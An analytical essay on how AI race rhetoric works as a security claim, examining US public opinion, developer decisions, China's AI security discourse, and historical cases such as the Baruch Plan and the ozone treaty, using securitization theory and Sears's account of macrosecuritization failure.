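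Many of the same people accept that there is a contest. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, yet most also wanted development to slow down. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent called competing with China important, while 81 per cent put safety ahead of leading on innovation. These positions conflict only if the United States slows down alone. Change Research found in March 2025 that a majority also wanted to slow China's development, so some respondents may be hoping for a slower race that their country still wins.

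How much Americans appear to care about the contest depends on which answers are counted. The 69 per cent figure probably combines "very" and "somewhat" important, as Quinnipiac's figure for guardrails does. Pew Research Center (2026) counted only those who called American leadership in AI extremely or very important and got 43 per cent. Believing that China is ahead doesn't make people anxious to catch up. In the same June survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, about three times as many as named the United States.

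The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, found a similar order of priorities in a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China, Republicans more often than Democrats. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, told the Los Angeles Times that she could not accept the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

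In that sample, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 54 per cent of Republicans, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The figure has barely changed with the wording of the question or the news. YouGov found 63 per cent in July, as did Pew Research Center in a February survey reported in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Fear over the summer's incidents with AI agents cannot be the main cause, because the February survey came before them. Only 2 per cent in the Pew and YouGov polls thought AI was moving too slowly, but 8 per cent did in the AP-NORC poll, which asked specifically about development in the United States.

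In the theory's terms, the public has withheld moral support for dropping review. Its only formal power to stop anyone from doing so is at elections, and the November midterms are a poor guide to what voters think of the race claim. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that political funds backing faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. But much of the anger was about data centers. CBS News, in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), reports that large majorities opposed having one in their community, and its earlier polling linked this to worries about the environment and local resources. A vote against a data center because of the electricity bill does not show what the voter thinks about safety testing.

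### Developers

Inside an AI company, only the leadership and the board can waive a safety review, but a firm that depends on scarce researchers has reason to listen to its employees. Some employees have publicly backed deliberate pacing, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for it in an essay, so the race claim has lost moral support among the people who build the systems.

Audiences with formal power have accepted the race claim in some cases and rejected it in others. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, its leaders gave competitors' conduct as a reason. This is the strongest American case of acceptance because the people entitled to make the decision made it and explicitly linked it to rivals, two features that are hard to find together. However, the threat was a careless competitor, which might well be American, and Anthropic claimed to be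 protecting society at large.

OpenAI's leaders could have relied on much the same argument a few months later, but they did not. They paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra while other companies kept releasing models. If a developer really could not stop while its rivals continued, OpenAI would have carried on.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's leaders were weighing a harm that had already happened against a lead they might lose. The pauses were also limited, and a company near the front can pause more easily than one trying to catch up. The pauses show that the race does not compel every developer to keep going. They are weaker evidence of what the same leaders would do without an embarrassing accident, or with a rival about to pass them for good.

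### Lobbying and ideology as rival explanations

Perhaps the race claim has changed very little, and companies that wanted fewer rules found politicians who already disliked regulation. Rosenberg describes how leaders use outside threats to win policies only loosely related to them. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the Eisenhower administration passed a large education bill by calling it the National Defense Education Act. Its supporters shared a fear of Soviet science but had different plans for American schools. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer that almost any proposal can succeed in Washington once its backers tie it to China.

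The timing of some decisions supports this explanation. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right. But R1 could not have caused the repeal, which Republicans had promised months earlier. Trump's later approval of chip sales also supports the explanation, because Nvidia wanted the sales and they were an odd response to a mortal danger. In 2026 the industry used cost to argue for the same exemption it had sought by mentioning China, so it probably wanted the exemption for its own sake.

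Lobbying cannot explain the refusals, though. The industry lost in the Senate by 98 votes and failed to stop the governor of Connecticut. Its political funds did badly in November, although the largest, set up by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, had raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that would help China win. Money and personal ties have had more effect on the White House, where several of Trump's chief AI advisers came from technology investment or AI companies. Ideology doesn't explain everything either. Republicans led the effort to remove the moratorium in the Senate, wrote the Utah bill, and helped found the new House caucus. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant slower development.

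The threat claim seems to have an independent effect on the debate over chip exports. Support for tighter controls is bipartisan, even though Nvidia, one of the country's most powerful companies, opposes them and has the president's sympathy. If lobbying decided everything, Congress would not be trying to shut Nvidia out of a huge market. Members appear to believe that China's progress is dangerous, and they have chosen a measure that holds China back without affecting domestic safety review.

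None of this shows whether the audiences judged well. Senators may have underrated China, and a public that thinks AI is moving too fast may be wrong about the harm a pause would do. In the table, "threat" means the idea that a rival's progress is dangerous, and "measure" means anything that would drop, block or prevent safety rules.

| Audience | Request | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | Bar state AI laws for ten years (2025); override some of them (2026) | Passed the ban in a budget bill by one vote; sponsor now rewriting the 2026 bill to keep stronger state laws | Threat widely accepted; 2025 vote is weak evidence for the measure, and support has since shrunk |
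| Senate | The same ten-year ban | Removed it, 99–1, on 1 July 2025 | Measure refused; most senators did not have to reject the threat |
| President | Remove rules, override state laws, avoid a slowdown | Ordered lawsuits against state laws in December 2025; agreed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 | Measure accepted, except that voluntary review remains; threat accepted in speeches but not consistently on chips |
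| State governments | Drop or weaken AI laws | Connecticut signed its law; Utah's bill died; Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one | Mixed on the measure; little sign that China decided any of these cases |
| Public | Prefer speed to safety rules | 80% kept the rules in 2025; 86% backed independent standards in September 2026 | Threat largely accepted; measure refused, without formal power |
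| Anthropic's leaders | Keep going if careless rivals do | Withdrew the promise to pause in February 2026 | Measure accepted; the rivals were other companies |
| OpenAI's leaders | Keep going while rivals advance | Paused training and shelved a release in 2026 | Measure refused, after an accident of the company's own |

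## Race claims in China, and how each side's claims feed the other's

China's government also treats AI as a matter of security, but securitization theory was developed around democracies, where parliaments, voters and a free press can reject a security claim. China's legislature will not vote down the Communist Party's AI policy, and no independent newspaper will campaign against it, so the country's leaders seem to have no reason to persuade anyone that survival is at stake.

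### Security speech without elections

The political scientist Juha Vuori heard this objection from referees and at conferences. In *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation* (2008), he argued that the theory can cover governments like China's, and he developed the argument in his dissertation on Chinese politics, *How to Do Security with Words* (2011).

Vuori starts from the premise that nobody rules by force alone, because someone has to carry out the orders and a leader who had to coerce every soldier and local official would soon lose power. Authoritarian governments therefore usually present repression as a necessary answer to a threat. They could often act without explaining themselves, but unexplained force reduces their legitimacy and makes them look weak. A security claim can also free them from ordinary morality or from the doctrine that the leadership is never wrong, much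 as it frees elected leaders from parliamentary procedure. Even Mao cited threats to justify dissolving the rules during the Cultural Revolution.

Vuori distinguishes five uses of security speech. In each, the speaker claims that something worth saving is under threat, warns of what will follow, and then adds a further speech act that depends on the purpose.

| Purpose | Further act | What the speaker wants |
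|---|---|---|
| Put an issue on the agenda | Urges decision-makers to act | Agreement |
| Justify a planned measure | Requests acceptance | Legitimacy |
| Deter an opponent | Makes a formal declaration | Intimidation |
| Control people | Requires compliance | Obedience and discipline |
| Justify something already done | Explains it | Legitimacy |

Wæver's original theory describes only the second use. The last use fits Deng Xiaoping's speech to the martial law troops in Beijing on 9 June 1989, days after the army had crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. Deng no longer needed permission for the crackdown, but he still had to justify it to the soldiers who had carried it out.

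Control matters most for AI policy in China. A provincial official who hears from Beijing that AI is vital to national security has received an instruction and a reason for it. Vuori accepts that such speech may not break any rules, in which case it would fail the baseline test.

Acceptance is also harder to observe, because an outsider has to look for protests, revolts within the elite, or quiet non-cooperation. The Party's leaders called the Tiananmen demonstrations of 1976 counter-revolutionary, but the Party later reversed that verdict, and Vuori treats the episode as a failure of security politics. So refusal is possible in China, though it may take years to become visible.

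### Four audiences that cannot vote

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) applies the theory to official Chinese statements about AI. In Zeng's account, the central government is the securitizing actor, and it wants to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness, the regime's concern for its own security, and tension between the great powers all encouraged this rhetoric.

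None of the four audiences can veto the central government's plans, but they do most of the work of carrying them out. According to Wu (2025), a law article comparing the two countries, Chinese local governments have played a pivotal role in implementing AI policy and experimenting with it, and technology companies increasingly act as co-regulators. These audiences can put little effort into a plan more easily than they can refuse it. A city might, for example, relabel an old industrial park as an AI zone to collect the subsidy.

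Zeng thinks the security talk helps convince people at home but could damage China's aims, because it pushes AI development in an inward-looking, nationalistic direction that may harm the industry. It is less clear whether the talk led to any rules being set aside. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of state planning, heavy investment and minimal regulation, so there were few AI rules to suspend. The case fits Vuori's idea of security speech as a means of discipline better than the Copenhagen School's idea of emergency.

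### A threat that brought more control

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, alarmed Chinese officials. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, found that they feared both losing ground to the United States and damage to the Party's ideology and hold on power. A foreign competitor had pulled ahead, and its product could answer political questions in ways no censor had approved. China responded by regulating generative AI at home while continuing to develop its own systems.

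American speakers usually cite a rival's progress as a reason to remove rules, while in China fear of the same technology led to more rules. The difference lies largely in the referent object, the thing said to need protection. Testing a chatbot before release slows a nation trying to protect its lead over a rival, but it helps protect the Party's rule, which an unchecked chatbot could threaten no matter who built it.

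The new rules extended existing controls. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* says regulators began their campaign to rein in companies' algorithms in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, and describes the obligations on generative AI as cumbersome. These obligations are partly meant to stop chatbots from returning politically undesirable information. Testing and registering a chatbot before release is a form of safety review, but a model trained to avoid forbidden subjects might still help someone write malicious code.

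Fear of falling behind also persisted. *A Reshaped World*, by scholars at Huaqiao University, argued after ChatGPT's launch that leadership in AI would be pivotal to the global distribution of power. Officials could act on both fears at once by controlling what the models said while encouraging companies to build better ones. But companies bore the cost of compliance, a burden the government was willing to place on its own developers during the race.

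### Safety in three sets of documents

If officials in different countries mean different things by "safety", a threat claim will not lead to the same policy everywhere. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested this on official texts from the European Union, the United States and China dated 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

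They moved a 15-word window along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. For each jurisdiction, they drew a network linking terms that appeared together more often than chance would predict. They then measured which terms had the most links and which were linked to other well-connected terms. They also ranked the words most strongly associated with "safety", using a score that is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always appear together.

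| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | "High risk" | "Risk" | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Terms central to enforcement | Conformity assessment, notified bodies | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Word closest to "safety", with score | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |
| Windows containing that word | 975 | 15 | 135 |

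Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. In their reading, the EU certifies a product, American agencies manage the performance of a system in each sector, and China's government keeps a service from disturbing social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and expect it to hinder international agreements that depend on a shared meaning of AI safety.

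The counts support some of these results much better than others. If the window moves one word at a time, a word used once falls into 15 windows, so "robustness" and the second-ranked "reliability" each seem to occur only once in the American texts. The American result therefore rests on very little evidence, whereas "health" must occur at least 65 times in the European texts. The Chinese result has a firmer basis, with about nine uses of "stability", nearly all of them close to *anquan*. But *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which the researchers counted separately in English, so some of the contrast comes from the languages. *Towards a global security studies* (Nyman, 2023) similarly argues that the concept of security has always carried history and culture with it.

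The documents Guo and Zhang study are also mostly rules and strategies, not race rhetoric. They assume that all three governments have securitized AI, but certifying products could just as well be riskification or normal politics. They go too far when they argue that the governments' different objects invalidate explanations based on great-power rivalry, since two governments can write very different rules for chatbots and still compete for the same advanced chips. The study does support the narrower claim that Chinese official texts connect AI safety with social stability, which agrees with Zeng's account of why a threat claim there led to more control.

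### How a claim returns as evidence

Suppose an American executive tells a Senate committee that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world permanently, so regulation must wait. Senators hear this partly as lobbying for lighter rules. Analysts in Beijing cannot discount it as easily, because a country that believed the claim would use its lead against them. They recommend more money for Chinese chips and military AI. American officials then cite the spending as proof that China was racing all along, which gives the executive stronger evidence to present to the committee.

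Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes a feedback loop in race claims. She points out that AI companies address their warnings to Washington, but China is an audience too. If its leaders believed that second place meant permanent subjugation, they would have reason to do whatever it took to catch up. If they thought they could not catch up, they would have reason to stop everyone's progress, perhaps by disrupting the production of advanced chips or even moving against Taiwan, though this is conjecture.

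*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) provides the best evidence that American plans alarm Chinese readers. It examines 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, mostly by military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined.

Chinese defence writers showed little interest in military AI until 2015. Late in 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping America's military lead through new technology. Many Chinese strategists read it as a plan to widen the gap with China and Russia. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and Chinese military researchers immediately studied it as a model for command decisions.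 Hu Xiaofeng of the People's Liberation Army's National Defence University warned about AI that "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". He was describing a point of no return, as Aschenbrenner did for an American audience eight years later.

The White House published two papers on AI strategy in 2016, and many Chinese strategists concluded from them that AI had become an American national priority. China's State Council issued its own AI plan in July 2017, and foreign analysts noticed that it closely resembled the American papers in its aims and even its details. American officials and companies then treated the Chinese plan as the start of a race, so each government saw its own document as a response to the other's.

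A similar exchange followed over chips. *Defense Dossier* (2024), a bulletin from the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, traces the U.S. export controls back to the National Security Commission on AI, whose 2021 report identified advanced chips as a point of leverage. The bulletin concludes that the controls accelerated Beijing's push to develop its own technology. Werner lists further Chinese responses, including restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, which chip makers need, and a $47.5 billion fund for the domestic chip industry. Another round began with ChatGPT, which caused alarm in China before DeepSeek's success caused alarm in the United States.

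These sequences fit the loop, but they don't show enough about the effect of rhetoric to support Werner's argument. Chinese writers reacted mainly to strategy papers, a Go program and trade restrictions, and they might have done so even if no American executive had mentioned a race. Zeng also selected articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, which favours enthusiasts, and the articles are not official policy. A few authors were sceptical, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that adopting AI hastily could bring the army "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

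### The security dilemma

International relations scholars call the underlying problem a security dilemma. The steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe, whether or not the first intends any harm. The second state then takes its own precautions, which frighten the first. Both can end up worse off even if neither wants a war or makes a speech about the threat.

AI makes the security dilemma harder to escape because the same chips and models serve civilian and military purposes. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that the difficulty also depends on the country. Foreign governments ask how far private companies must obey the state and how closely civilian and military industry work together. The closer these ties, the less they can trust that a civilian purchase will stay in civilian use.

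From the 1990s, American policy allowed dual-use exports to China for civilian purposes but refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its armed forces. Washington found this distinction harder to maintain under Xi Jinping, who has drawn companies and other parts of society into national security work, and it changed to country-wide restrictions in October 2022. American officials said the target was the Chinese military, but some analysts saw an attempt to stop China from becoming an advanced economy. Kot concedes that a single case cannot establish the theory.

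Race rhetoric adds to the security dilemma because foreign governments see a stated intention alongside an ambiguous capability. It can also blur the line between companies and the state. If Congress adopted the commission's Manhattan Project proposal, American AI companies would work under government contracts and priority orders. Chinese officials would then have the same grounds for distrusting them that American officials have for distrusting Chinese firms.

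The dilemma assumes that both sides mainly want safety. If one government intends to use AI to dominate the other, the other is right to be afraid, and reassurance would be a mistake. Kot's research cannot settle which situation applies because it is about how Americans perceived China.

### Would China have done it anyway?

Someone who takes the Chinese threat seriously can object that American rhetoric had little to do with China's pursuit of AI, and much of the record supports this. *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance* (Zeng 2020) ties the Party's AI ambitions to economic growth, social stability and ideology, all of which matter to its legitimacy. China's government wanted AI to improve public services and strengthen its own rule. By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, Chinese AI equity investment reached 48 per cent of the global total in 2017, so investors were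 already committing large sums before the threat had matured. Werner herself thinks that talent, capital and access to openly released models matter far more than security talk to whether China catches up.

China had its own domestic reasons to pursue advanced AI and would almost certainly have done so without prompting from America. Those reasons explain less well why Chinese defence writers suddenly took up the subject in 2015 and 2016, or why they measured their army's progress mainly against American plans. The rapid improvement of AI, which armed forces everywhere noticed, partly explains this too. The case for feedback between the two countries is strongest on chips. Chinese companies had been buying advanced American chips, and American export controls gave them and their government a pressing reason to find replacements.

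An American official who cites China's chip fund as proof of hostile intent is citing, in part, a response to American policy. The fund is therefore not independent confirmation of the original warning, and repeating the warning is likely to affect what China builds next. A military system that China built out of fear of the United States could still do as much damage as one it built out of ambition, and Washington would have to deal with it either way.

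## Saving the nation or saving humanity

In race claims made in Washington and Beijing, the danger is another country. Others argue that the danger is the technology itself, because advanced AI could kill people everywhere or take control away from them, whoever builds it first. They conclude that every developer must hold back. Both claims can be securitizing moves, and both can rest on the same forecast of how capable AI will become. They call for opposite actions because their referent objects differ. People who want to save the nation try to outrun the rival, while those who want to save humanity need the rival to slow down too.

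In the 25 American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied, government documents treated AI as a matter of national security, while most scientific and technical organizations presented humanity as the thing in danger. Their examples include three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists. One statement warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Aschenbrenner is an exception, an expert whose essay focuses on the danger to the nation.

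### Claims larger than a state

In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver define a macrosecuritization as a securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilization or humanity, and which groups many smaller threats under one central danger. The Cold War is the standard case. Governments on both sides came to treat a civil war in Africa or an election in Italy as part of a single struggle, and the larger threat often limited quarrels between allies. Scholars have proposed the War on Terror, climate change and opposition to nuclear weapons as further cases, and Vuori examines how China's government has used macrosecuritization.

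The group to be saved can be very large and still exclude the rival. Cold War leaders spoke of saving the West or socialism, and Aschenbrenner wrote of saving the free world. Read literally, his claim is a macrosecuritization, since the free world is larger than any state. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still class it as national, because the United States stands in for the free world and China is the threat. Excluding the rival matters for AI because a speaker who excludes China can't ask it for restraint as a fellow victim, and can only try to beat or deter it.

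Buzan and Wæver argue that most securitization takes place between states and similar groups because such groups easily come to see each other as threats, and because a speaker who appeals to the whole world has trouble finding an audience. A president who wants to race needs the consent of one legislature at most, whereas a scientist who wants worldwide restraint needs both Washington and Beijing to agree while officials in each capital are hearing that the other country is the danger.

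### Why great powers fail, according to Sears

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wrote the fullest account of why claims about saving humanity tend to lose to claims about saving the nation. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed that security policy should aim at the survival of humankind, and argued that a focus on national security could make the gravest dangers worse. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, he asked why states repeatedly fail to act against dangers that could end civilization. He defended it in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), and died five months later, before he could turn it into a book.

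Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a process in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and argues that emergency measures could still save everyone, yet the response of governments falls short of what it would take to lessen or end the danger. Under this definition, unlike the Copenhagen School's, a claim that every government accepts can still fail if governments do too little about it.

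Sears's explanation starts from the lack of any world authority that could speak and act for humanity, which leaves the decision to the great powers. In another paper he redefined these as the states able to destroy humanity, and he counted the United States, Russia and China. Their leaders hear two competing stories about the same danger, which he called "humanity securitization" and "national securitization". The great powers have room to agree when the humanity story prevails, but they put their own power first when the national one does.

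The abstract of the thesis, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three factors that decide whether the national story or the story about humanity prevails: how stable the balance of power is, which groups inside each country can sway the state and what they want, and what political leaders believe about the threats. If these conditions favour the national story, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

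Sears studied ten cases, three of them in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014. Four of the ten count as at least partial successes: limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, the ban on biological weapons, the response to the ozone hole, and the response to nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would chill the planet. The six failures are international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI.

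Belfield (2023), a Cambridge colleague, questions some of this sorting in the tribute *Nathan Sears*. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, so it is odd to count the convention as a success. Belfield also suggests that the limits on anti-ballistic missiles that Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 were a good example of great-power cooperation. There are only ten cases in the set, so changing one or two verdicts matters.

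### The Baruch Plan

In the atomic case, the two stories competed within a single year. In January 1946 the first resolution of the UN General Assembly set up a commission to work toward eliminating atomic weapons (Global Governance Forum, 2024). Leading scientists, including some who had built the bomb, had called for international control, and some politicians even favoured world government. In June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead". *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025), a study of nuclear deterrence, opens with this speech.

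Baruch's speech meets the criteria for a securitizing move. He presented everyone's survival as at stake and the choice as final, and he wanted to set aside the rule of national sovereignty. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, from uranium mining onward, and send inspectors into every country. It would punish violators, and no state could use its veto to avoid punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the controls were working.

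Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then agree on controls. Baruch's order required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans were still armed, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. At the end of December the commission endorsed the American version by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

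All of Sears's conditions favoured the national story. The United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was working hard to get it, so the balance of power was about to change. In Washington, the scientists who wanted international control lost influence to officials who wanted to keep the American lead. Neither Harry Truman nor Joseph Stalin was convinced that the bomb threatened humanity enough to justify giving up control of it. Truman seems to have been half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

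It is harder to show that the national story caused the failure. Even if Truman and Stalin had both sincerely feared for humanity, each would still have worried that the other would cheat during the changeover, and neither delegation had a solution to that. Distrust made the problem harder, but even friendly governments would have wanted proof. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer another explanation for the failure of these talks. They argue that policy makers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, in effect treating them as a permanent condition rather than an emergency to end. They find the same habit in the climate negotiations of 1987–1992.

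### The ozone layer

The ozone layer shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that it was thinning sharply over Antarctica every spring, and researchers soon traced the damage to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs. They later strengthened the agreement to phase them out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

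| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Ozone layer, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| What governments had to give up | A decisive weapon, or the chance to build one | Cheap industrial gases with possible substitutes |
| What a cheat would gain | Military advantage over everyone else | Small commercial savings |
| Who had to move first | One country, which already had the bomb | Nobody in particular; all could cut together |
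| Use against a rival | The main reason to want it | None |

The contrast fits Sears's thesis, since leaders could not tell a national story about a gas that nobody could use as a weapon. It fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that governments gave up something they valued little in 1987 and refused to give up something they valued highly in 1946. The story leaders told may have depended on what was at stake, in which case it had little effect of its own on the outcome.

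The other successes raise the same doubt. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons let the great powers keep theirs, and a country with hydrogen bombs loses little by renouncing biological weapons. In these cases national interest and humanity's interest mostly coincided. The ozone agreement was also closer to normal politics than to an extraordinary measure. Governments commissioned scientific assessments, bargained with each other and with industry, and agreed on a timetable that they could revise.

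### The case against Aschenbrenner

In 2024 a critic applied Sears's thesis to Aschenbrenner's essay, arguing that the essay made the dangerous world it described more likely. Aschenbrenner presented a government takeover of AI development as inevitable. But AI on the scale he imagined would cost vast sums, which the government would spend only if enough people accepted that the nation's survival required it. If they did not, the critic argued, superintelligence would take longer to arrive, and governments would give up much less by pausing than Aschenbrenner supposed.

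Aschenbrenner also promised that a healthy lead would leave time for safety. His critic doubted that a government mobilized for survival would use the time that way. To do so, it would have to stop treating AI as a race just when racing had put it ahead. American officials continued the Manhattan Project after they knew that Germany had no bomb. Officials can also believe in a race that does not exist, as they did with the "missile gap".

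Aschenbrenner's forecast can also be used to argue against his conclusion. If superintelligence could defeat even nuclear deterrence, as he forecast, other nuclear powers that know this have a reason to attack before the leading country builds it. The critic concluded that they also have a reason to agree that nobody should build it. Such an agreement might be easier to reach than the one Baruch proposed, because superintelligence does not exist yet and nobody would have to disarm first. The American and Soviet governments also took only about a year to draft and argue over a plan in 1946, which suggests that a short deadline need not rule out a serious attempt.

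One of several objections to the critique concerned its claim that national securitization is "definitionally" dangerous. The critic had argued that it leads to macrosecuritization failure, which by definition includes not dealing with the threat. A reader replied that nobody can prove a fact about the world by definition. The critic accepted that the wording was poor and restated the claim as a causal one, that governments respond badly because the national story has won. The historical record could confirm or refute this version. The critic also conceded that the definition is slippery, because governments might deal with a danger effectively even though the attempt to securitize it for humanity had failed. A researcher who judges which story won by whether the danger persisted will always find a link between the national story and a bad response, whatever happened.

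The same reader thought the argument relied too heavily on Sears's authority and on abstract parallels, since AI is an unusual technology. The critic replied that the case rested on three detailed histories and several shorter ones. But one of the three is AI itself, and because nobody knows how that will turn out, it cannot be evidence about the outcome. The other two are a clear failure in 1946 and a success in 1972 that the Soviet Union was already undermining.

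This reader, who was starting to agree with Aschenbrenner, also asked what else could be done if neither a pause nor worldwide agreement was likely. Another agreed that Aschenbrenner had wrongly treated his conclusion as inevitable, but noted that this doesn't make the opposite conclusion right. A third pointed to a disagreement that history cannot settle. Aschenbrenner believed that researchers with a lead could make superintelligence safe in a matter of months. Someone who expects the work to take decades, or doubts that it is possible, has much less reason to value the lead.

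### National measures that protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells agree with Sears that a contest to defeat a rival can wreck cooperation, but they deny that national and global security must conflict. Following Buzan and Wæver, they call the link between the two levels positive when governments share a definition of the threat and negative when governments define each other as the threat.

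Their main example is a government worried that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. To protect its own citizens, it might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or require closer screening of orders for potentially harmful DNA sequences. These measures would make the work harder for an attacker in any country, so they would also make other countries safer, even though the government was not thinking of them. Governments everywhere also want to keep their monopoly on force, so they may share an interest in stopping private groups from acquiring such weapons.

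Even a measure with a hostile motive can help everyone. If Washington forced AI companies to guard their trained models so that China could not copy them, the same protections would keep the models from terrorists and criminals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the results depend less on whom a government wants to save than on which threat it has in mind and how it responds. They also think national action is often the more practical first step, because a government already has agencies that can act, while an international effort has to create them.

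Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite biological weapons as a precedent. States gave up their programmes out of national interest and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States ended its own programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and they think the world became safer as a result. The Soviet programme weakens this example considerably, because American restraint did not stop the Soviet Union from expanding its programme in secret, and the convention had no inspectors to find out.

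*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal written for national security experts, covers bioterrorism and loss of control over AI as well as competition between states. It recommends better protection of chips and information, which could also help other countries. But it also relies on a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its projects. This restrains a race by making each government afraid of the others. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list attacks on a leading country's data centers among the dangers of national securitization, so the threat of sabotage that is meant to keep the peace could also lead to conflict.

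Positive links therefore don't justify race rhetoric itself. Securing models and restricting dangerous biology add to safety review, and a government can justify both by citing the threat from terrorists or the technology itself. Dropping a safety test because a rival is close has no comparable benefit for the rest of the world, unless we assume the leading country will use its lead to protect everyone.

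### Missing the moment to agree

If the existing American bombs helped to sink the Baruch Plan, governments should agree on AI before anyone has superintelligence. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears's work, explains why they may miss the chance. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered all of humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. By the time the danger was widely recognized, states had built armed forces and alliances around the bomb, and abolishing it had become costly and difficult. This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about what it will do.

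Rabitz reaches a similar conclusion in a theory of how states bargain over regulating new technology. Early on, uncertainty and unequal capabilities prevent strong agreements. These obstacles shrink with time, but by then society's dependence on the technology is an obstacle. Together, the two arguments are discouraging for AI. No country yet has a superintelligence to give up, which makes a bargain easier, but it also means nobody can show doubters how dangerous one would be.

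Nuclear weapons also persist because the people alive at any given time seem to benefit from them. Many people believe that these weapons make major wars rarer but far more destructive. Deterrence may be unlikely to fail in any one year, but over enough years failure becomes almost certain. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because the present generation enjoys most of the benefits while much of the expected harm falls on people in the distant future. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems.

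The article on lock-in applies this to AI only tentatively. Each more capable system could bring large profits and a small added chance of disaster, so each step might look worthwhile to whoever takes it. The parallel fails if AI is a danger people face only once. On that view, making superintelligence safe would solve the problem for good, whereas a nuclear arsenal is dangerous for as long as it exists. But making AI safe may be long, messy work that can be reversed, in which case the danger would recur, as it does with nuclear weapons.

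Race rhetoric could speed up lock-in whichever view is right. A national crash programme would create agencies, contractors and military plans that depend on it, as the Manhattan Project did. Those who want to gain a lead first and become cautious afterwards would then face officials and companies with an interest in continuing it.

### Who speaks for humanity

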